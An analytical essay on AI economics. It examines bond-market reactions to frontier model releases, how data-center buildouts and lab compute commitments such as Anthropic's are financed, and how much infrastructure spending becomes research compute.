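*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI could change the whole economy, these releases should move even the prices of government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

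Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell after the release. At some maturities the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate when an AI will meet a demanding definition of general intelligence that includes robotics. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. To check whether the declines were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates, and separately with changes found after shifting the bond data forward or backward in time. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large, after a correction for testing many bonds.

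| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The result for good news is fairly strong in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one. Its direction stays the same when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any two or three releases, or control for economic surprises. They had already reported falling yields in an earlier version covering only 2023 and 2024, and the pattern for good news continued in 2025. But the labs' 16 release dates in 2025 were so close together that, with the longer window, an average trading day fell inside about four windows at once. A statistical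 model can separate the effects of these releases only by assuming that they are similar.

Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the simple theory is right, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. These results are very odd, because it is hard to see why investors would become so pessimistic about growth each time AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

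Economists have since offered other explanations. Caleb Maresca suggests that the people who buy safe bonds may not be those who gain from AI. In the model excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Both results come from reasonable assumptions, so theory alone doesn't settle which way rates should move.

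The extra saving by capital owners in Caballero's model would also push yields down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that faster growth would make American government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Wachter and Wachter think the effect could still be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points if AI permanently raised growth by two points.

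Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that bond investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is, though the finding is based on a small number of releases.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise when the forecast date for AGI moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

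The study is good evidence that news about AI reaches bond investors and that they think it matters beyond the technology industry. But someone who watches interest rates for signs of AGI can't yet be sure whether to look for a rise or a fall, at least when the change is small.

### How high share prices and quiet bond yields can coexist

Investors might pay high prices for AI companies because they expect those companies to take a larger share of a fairly ordinary economy. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI's share of output rises from about 3% to 8%, while annual economic growth increases by less than a percentage point. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Even in the singularity scenario, it rises by only about half a point, partly because greater uncertainty makes people save more. Stable bond yields are therefore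 compatible with everything Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending, but they count against the much more extreme future that Chow and colleagues had in mind, with sustained growth of 30%.

Shares and bonds can also diverge if AI transforms the economy but spreads the gains unevenly. Suppose workers earn 60 of a national income of 100, and shareholders receive 40. AI then doubles the total to 200, but workers' income falls to 45 while shareholders' rises to 155. Share prices rise in anticipation. Workers who expect to earn less want to save more now, and if they buy mostly safe assets, they push bond prices up and yields down. Shareholders may want to borrow against their future wealth, which pushes yields up, so the result depends partly on how easily they can borrow.

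On this account, share prices should jump when an impressive model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the releases. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because share prices swing much more than bond yields, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Investors may also demand a higher return for the risk that AI brings, which would cancel some of the gain from higher expected profits. In Maresca's 2026 model, the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

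### Counting one forecast twice

Sarma and colleagues include a "market weight signal" among their methods of forecasting AGI. They write that capital investment "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". This has some merit, since labs can see their unreleased models, cloud companies can see their customers' orders, and both lose money if they are wrong. But investment adds evidence only to the extent that it reflects information the forecaster hasn't already counted.

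Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A respected lab then predicts that AGI will arrive by that date. She thinks the lab would be three times as likely to predict this if it were true as if it were false, so she triples her odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. Next she sees companies start to build enormous data centers. How much she should change her estimate depends on why they are building them.

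| Why the companies build | The odds multiply by | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| They have separate evidence as good as the lab's | 3 | 69% |
| They have some evidence of their own | 1.5 | 53% |
| They read the lab's prediction and believed it | 1 | 43% |

In the last case the companies would have built whether or not the prediction was right, so she learns nothing new about it from their spending. If she moves to 69% anyway, she has counted the lab's evidence twice. The error can also spread. She might publish her 69%, and investors might respond with still more money. If another forecaster then treats that money as new evidence worth another factor of three, the estimate rises to 87%, even though both increases rest on the original prediction.

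Real builders probably fall between these cases. Their spending is a weak signal of AGI in particular, since companies do some of it only to keep up with rivals and it kept growing when prominent forecasts moved later. Sarma and colleagues write that models based on compute "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI", and devote a section to how forecasts affect the outcomes they predict.

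Copied spending can still make AGI more likely, because it buys computers that researchers can use. A forecaster should count that effect as a cause of progress, not as another independent estimate of when AGI will arrive. Many forecasting models already include it, since they project AI progress from trends in chips and hardware investment. A forecaster who relies on such a model and then shortens her timeline further because investors seem confident is counting the same spending twice.

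## Who finances the buildout, and who bears the loss if it fails?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt data center for training AI at about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, the power supply for $0.4 billion, and chips and other equipment for the remaining $5.6 billion. The company that uses the compute may own none of this, and the owner has often borrowed much of the money. Most large projects combine several of the sources of funding below.

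| Source of money | How it works | Who loses first if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | A company spends what its existing business earns | Its shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | A company borrows from investors and owes the money whatever happens to the project | Its shareholders, then the bondholders if the company cannot pay |
| Private credit | An investment fund lends directly to the borrower, outside the public bond market | The borrower's owners, then the fund's investors |
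| Special-purpose vehicle | A new company owns a single project and borrows against it | The vehicle's owners, then its lenders, unless someone has guaranteed the debt |
| Lease | One company owns the asset and another pays rent | The tenant while the lease lasts, then the owner |
| Vendor financing | A supplier invests in its customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts | The supplier, alongside the customer's other backers |
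| Share sale | A company sells part of itself | Whoever holds the shares |

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' extra compute will require about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. Debt would cover about 40% of the total, and about $800 billion of that debt would come from private credit. Some projects borrow a larger share than this average. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power, where debt often covers 70–80% of the cost.

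### The move from cash to debt

Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The price of insuring against their default also rose, especially for the firms with weaker credit ratings. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected firms to rely increasingly on debt. They judged the risk to the financial system moderate, but warned that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied.

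By August, the rating agency S&P expected all six companies it studied, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). It did not expect a recovery until 2029. Even that date depends on a forecast about AI, because S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow from 2028.

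The third-quarter results mostly fit S&P's forecast. 王 reports that free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, for a combined total of about −$26 billion. On top of its AI spending, Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own chips, which lowered its figure. Late deliveries held back Microsoft's spending, but its free cash flow would probably have been positive without them.

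A data center earns its revenue over many years, so negative free cash flow doesn't show that the investment is failing, but shareholders have noticed it. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes a sharp fall in Meta's shares after results that at first looked strong.

### One campus, from owner to guarantor

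Meta's Hyperion campus will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and should open in 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh uses it to show how a company can pay for a data center without appearing to borrow.

Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from outside investors, about 90% of the project's $30 billion cost. By Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmarks, buildings and power for 2 gigawatts would cost about $26 billion and the equipment another $56 billion, so the $30 billion probably doesn't cover most of the chips.

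Meta is the only tenant, with five four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049. At each renewal, it can give up some or all of the campus. The venture then puts whatever Meta gives up on sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a minimum set in the contract. Lenders call this a residual value guarantee.

Suppose Meta left in 2033, the guaranteed minimum was $22 billion, and the best offer for the campus was $12 billion. Meta would pay the $10 billion difference, and the venture would use the combined $22 billion to repay its lenders. Blue Owl and Meta, as owners, would keep whatever remained. The lenders should lose money only if Meta could not honor its guarantee.

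S&P rated the debt just one notch below Meta's own, but Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds. Meta pays the difference, more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, through higher rent. In return, American accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The guarantee costs nothing if the campus sells for more than the minimum, so Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the risk when he says that one of the two is certain to come due.

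He thinks the arrangement is worth far more than $5 billion to Meta because investors value Meta like a software company and might stop doing so if the debt were visible. This explanation works only if shareholders overlook an obligation that rating agencies can see. Some of the extra interest may instead be the price of being able to leave the arrangement.

The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but are mostly left out of the company's accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

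### Lending to a lab

Lenders accept Meta's guarantee because Meta has a large, profitable advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that they could not support large infrastructure financing on their own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this with help from its suppliers.

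A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers what is still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last.

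Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $24 billion to the protected lenders and $4 billion to the unprotected lenders, and the chips then sold for $14 billion. The protected lenders would take the $14 billion, and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $10 billion. The unprotected lenders would lose all $4 billion. They earn 8.5% interest for taking that risk, while most of the protected lenders earn 5.75%.

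Five companies have borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

When Anthropic announced this program, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, too little to repay nearly $50 billion of debt. The lenders relied on a forecast that Anthropic would grow, or on Broadcom and Google to pay if it did not, and they could do either without expecting AGI.

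Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. The Anthropic deals support this, and the unprotected $4.5 billion shows that some lenders would take the lab's risk directly. But the conclusion depends on suppliers being willing to guarantee much more. Broadcom and its partners want their platform to support over 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take about $700 billion, and guaranteeing the same share would expose Broadcom to nearly $600 billion in possible losses.

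### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic had to describe its compute commitments to prospective shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) list the largest of these commitments disclosed in the prospectus and its first amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
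|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
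| Google and others, for TPU capacity | An estimated $125–150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery and use |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums, which total $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the computers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, under five-year leases for computing capacity that partners will house and manage.

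Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by almost a factor of two. The company's October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own, each adding up a different selection of the contracts it described. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives both the lowest of these sums and one of the highest. Anthropic supplied its own figure in November and then revised it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports a separate count from a contract tracker.

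| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases only |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus the capacity for 2028–31 |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed contracts on its list, with every "up to" amount counted in full |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases, apparently including the top estimate for 2028–31 |
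| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same total, November 10 |

The last figure is the best one for everything Anthropic has signed, but it overstates what the company must pay regardless of what happens. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, which is about two-thirds of the value on its list and about half of Anthropic's own total. The non-cancelable share of Anthropic's total could be higher, since AIStockWire's list omits some contracts. Outsiders have trouble finding all of the contracts. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced a $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave to a press release but could not find it in CoreWeave's regulatory filings.

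OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures are less certain. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and finds no published cancellation terms for most of them. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In the July presentation, OpenAI also projected that it would burn through $278 billion of cash, which investors or lenders would have to supply.

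### Long bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic buys compute years ahead but charges for most of its AI by usage. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Even if all of it arrived within a year, it would cover only 15% of the company's $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027.

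Anthropic can afford that first year. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, before the share sale. The later years will be harder to fund. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to come due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027. Compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter. At that ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

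Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to that quarter, so tripling again within a few years would be a sharp slowdown. But its customers could switch to a cheaper or better model within weeks, while its contract with Amazon runs for another decade. The company is trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to businesses that sign fixed multi-year contracts.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a cautious growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for what it orders if demand disappoints. By the company's own estimate, there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that growth will be even slower.

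### The November share sale

On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed just above $97 on their first day of trading, a gain of 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

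The $81.3 billion would pay for about fourteen months of compute commitments at the coming year's rate. The offer price valued the company at about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the multiple of 21 that private investors paid in May.

The new shareholders bear the risk alongside the founders, employees and earlier investors. If Anthropic ran short of money, suppliers and lenders would have a claim on what was left before shareholders did. The new shareholders also have little say over how much compute the company buys. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

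### When a supplier invests in its customer

In a circular deal, a supplier puts money into a company that buys from it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Both also supply OpenAI with compute.

Anthropic has similar arrangements. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on chips. The 9% interest adds to the debt instead of coming due in cash, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion.

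Suppliers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. They understand the product better than a bank does, and may be able to use or resell it if the customer defaults. The amounts also suggest that Google and Amazon are not simply buying their own services through Anthropic. This year's agreements would give Anthropic at most $30 billion from Google, a quarter of the minimum it owes Google's cloud, and $20 billion from Amazon, 18% of what it owes there. Customers and other investors would have to provide the rest.

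Critics worry that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares in the lab. If investors take the $7 billion as a sign of lasting demand and value the chip maker at 20 times its profits, they add $140 billion to its market value because of sales it funded itself.

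Whether this is happening depends on how much the lab earns from everyone else. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was well above its $9.9 billion compute bill, so its deals so far are better described as ordinary supplier finance. OpenAI is harder to judge because it has published less and expects to use up much more cash.

Suppliers can also withhold money when a lab most needs it. Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity, so new funding depends on further expansion.

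Shareholders in the suppliers already treat the labs' sales as their own risk. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. The gap arose because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some smaller suppliers have far more at stake relative to their size. The cloud company Nscale holds a commitment from a lab worth 3,133 times its yearly revenue.

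A supplier that has invested in its customer can lose in several ways at once. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose the full value of its shares in the company and the unpaid part of a $121.3 billion cloud contract. If Fluidstack then stopped paying its rent, Google would also owe money to the lenders that financed the data centers.

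## How much of the spending becomes compute for AI research?

Of every $100 that companies spend on AI infrastructure, perhaps $10 becomes computing power for research at the leading labs. The rest goes to buildings and power, higher prices, chips that are not running yet, and chips used for other work. The table follows the $100 through these stages. The share for price rises is an illustration, and the others are rounded estimates.

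| Stage | Share that remains | Left of the $100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking, without buildings and power | 65% | $65 | Estimates of 59–68% |
| The same equipment at prices without shortages | 83% | $54 | Illustrative: shortages add 20% to prices |
| Equipment already running | 80% | $43 | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
| Equipment that five leading labs use | 40% | $17 | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
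| Research rather than serving customers | 55% | $10 | Estimate for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Final training runs of released models | 10% | $1 | Estimate for OpenAI in 2024 |

These are averages, and fewer of the cuts may apply to money invested because of a forecast of early AGI. When investors fund a frontier lab directly, the fourth cut does not apply, so about $24 of their $100 would reach research, minus any profit the cloud company takes.

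### Chips, buildings and power

Goldman Sachs has published the cost assumptions behind its widely quoted estimate of AI infrastructure spending. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) puts the total at about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, with annual spending rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. Lee and Greenbaum start with Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-center sales and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment. They then add the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need. If analysts are too optimistic about Nvidia, the total is too high as well, so it isn't evidence of demand independent of their forecasts.

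They put the cost of one new Nvidia chip, with its share of the server, at $80,500. The chip draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads. A data center costs $15 million per megawatt, new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, and 15% of the space needed in 2026 already exists. Each chip therefore needs about $46,000 of building and $9,000 of power supply. Of every $100 spent, $59 goes to equipment, $34 to buildings and $7 to power. The equipment share is $65 in Alphabet's accounts and $68 for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt data center.

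Much of the equipment money is profit. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on these chips at roughly 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $50 and the same budget would buy twice as many chips. Their baseline leans toward the view that buyers would use more chips if they were cheaper, leaving total spending about the same. But the feedback loop depends on compute, and $7.6 trillion could buy very different amounts of it depending on chip prices.

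Some spending only replaces old chips. A company with $600 billion of chips that last six years must spend $100 billion a year to keep its fleet the same size. If better chips make the old ones not worth running after four years, it must spend $150 billion a year. Lee and Greenbaum consider the working life of chips their most influential assumption.

### When more money raises prices

Suppose factories can make only 10 million AI chips next year, whatever the price. If buyers spend $300 billion, they pay $30,000 a chip. If a bold forecast leads them to spend $400 billion, they pay $40,000 a chip and still get 10 million.

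Supply is rarely that rigid, because makers can add shifts, improve yields or divert parts from other products. If output rises by *e* percent when the price rises by 1%, then 1% more spending buys *e*/(1 + *e*) percent more compute.

| Extra output when the price rises 1% | Price if spending doubles | Compute if spending doubles | Compute gained per 1% more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 times | 1.00 times | 0% |
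| 0.5% | 1.59 times | 1.26 times | 0.33% |
| 1% | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 0.50% |
| 4% | 1.15 times | 1.74 times | 0.80% |

The last column shows the strength of the link between capital and compute. If this link passes on only a third of any change and the other three pass on nine tenths, an initial change grows by about a third. It would nearly triple if all four links passed on nine tenths.

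TrendForce expects higher prices to account for part of cloud companies' spending in 2027. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce recently raised its forecast of that year's spending growth at nine cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which adds nearly $100 billion based on its 2026 total. TrendForce's reasons include costlier server systems, shortages of memory and other parts, and the advance payments some suppliers require to secure supply. An advance payment counts toward the 2027 budget even if the parts arrive later.

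Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips had also risen about 30% by May 2026. At the new price, a fixed rental budget would buy 23% less compute. Anthropic had to buy about half of its third-quarter compute on expensive short-term contracts, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. Its compute bill rose 77% in one quarter, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts, and Anthropic had bought none of it the quarter before, the amount of compute it bought would have risen by only about 47%.

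Still, higher prices have not stopped growth in compute. Newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70%. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.6 times as much compute as in 2024, partly because newer chips provide more compute per dollar and perhaps partly because companies spent more of their budgets on AI. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, mainly because it sold more machines and less because prices rose. The 20% markup in the table of stages could easily be too high or too low, since nobody outside the industry can cleanly separate price increases caused by shortages from those that reflect better machines.

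### Chips that are waiting to run

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. When the total triples every year, chips sold in the past few months make up a large share of all the chips ever sold, so even a short delay leaves many idle. The idle share would shrink quickly if sales leveled off.

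CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Getting power can take far longer. Lee and Greenbaum list queues for grid connections, permits, skilled labor, transformers, switchgear, turbines and cooling systems among the causes of delay. A company that cannot get a grid connection can generate its own power, but then it may have to wait for a turbine.

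A power shortage hurts mainly by delaying projects, because power is a small part of their cost. By Goldman's figures, doubling the price of the power supply would add about 7% to the cost of a project. But if an $80,500 chip becomes obsolete after six years, each month it sits without power wastes about $1,100, and eight such months cost about as much as its $9,000 share of the power supply. A builder who already has the chips would do better to pay double for power now than to wait a year for the grid. Many builders time their chip orders to match the power connection, which leaves fewer chips idle but still delays the compute.

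In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, these bottlenecks delay the buildout without making it much smaller. The loop then takes longer, and companies duplicate some spending, for example by buying private generators that they would not need if the grid were ready. Lee and Greenbaum also describe a worse case, in which so many projects stall that investors start to doubt whether revenue will arrive in time, and companies cut their plans. Slow construction would then weaken confidence in the forecast that had attracted the investment, even if AI was improving as fast as expected.

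### Who uses the chips that are running

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The estimates include compute used to serve customers.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
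| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

That totals about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Google and Meta own far more chips than their labs use. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see. Other developers, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics, use much of the rest.

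The labs can therefore gain compute even when total supply is fixed, by outbidding other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The deal gave Anthropic much more compute and left xAI, now SpaceXAI, with less. If a forecast of early AGI leads a lab to buy compute from a bank or an advertising company instead of another lab, the total available for frontier research can increase without new construction.

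OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. If they had 20% of the world's AI compute and theirs grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then depend on how many chips the world makes. Epoch AI calculates that a lab in that position could keep quadrupling its compute each year only if AI capital spending more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

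### Research or customers

The table shows how four labs divided their compute between research and inference. It combines several Epoch AI estimates with two Chinese companies' disclosures.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion (projected) | About $7 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
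| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. About $4 billion of the $9.5 billion increase went to research, while serving customers accounted for more than half. Applying 2024's 74% research share to the new spending would therefore have greatly overstated the gain to research.

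Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Its revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it spent less than 19 cents on serving customers per dollar of revenue. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents per dollar on inference. The 2025 figures are based on press reports and may define inference differently, but a change this large probably reflects a real fall in the cost of serving customers, which lets a lab do more research on the same chips.

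Anthropic has also published data on its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It did so partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Being verifiable would also make compute useful in any agreement to slow development. For the week of July 13–20, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If every lab divided its research compute this way, about 60 cents of the original $100 would go to safety research. One week at one company is weak evidence for that, since a single large training run could change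 the shares substantially.

### Experiments and final training runs

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a lab's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The labs spent the rest on running experiments of various sizes, generating synthetic training data and developing models they never released.

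For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations in each final run, divided it by the number a chip completes in an hour, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. They then compared the total with the research compute spending in the companies' stock-market filings. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, the cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations because chips often sit idle between experiments.

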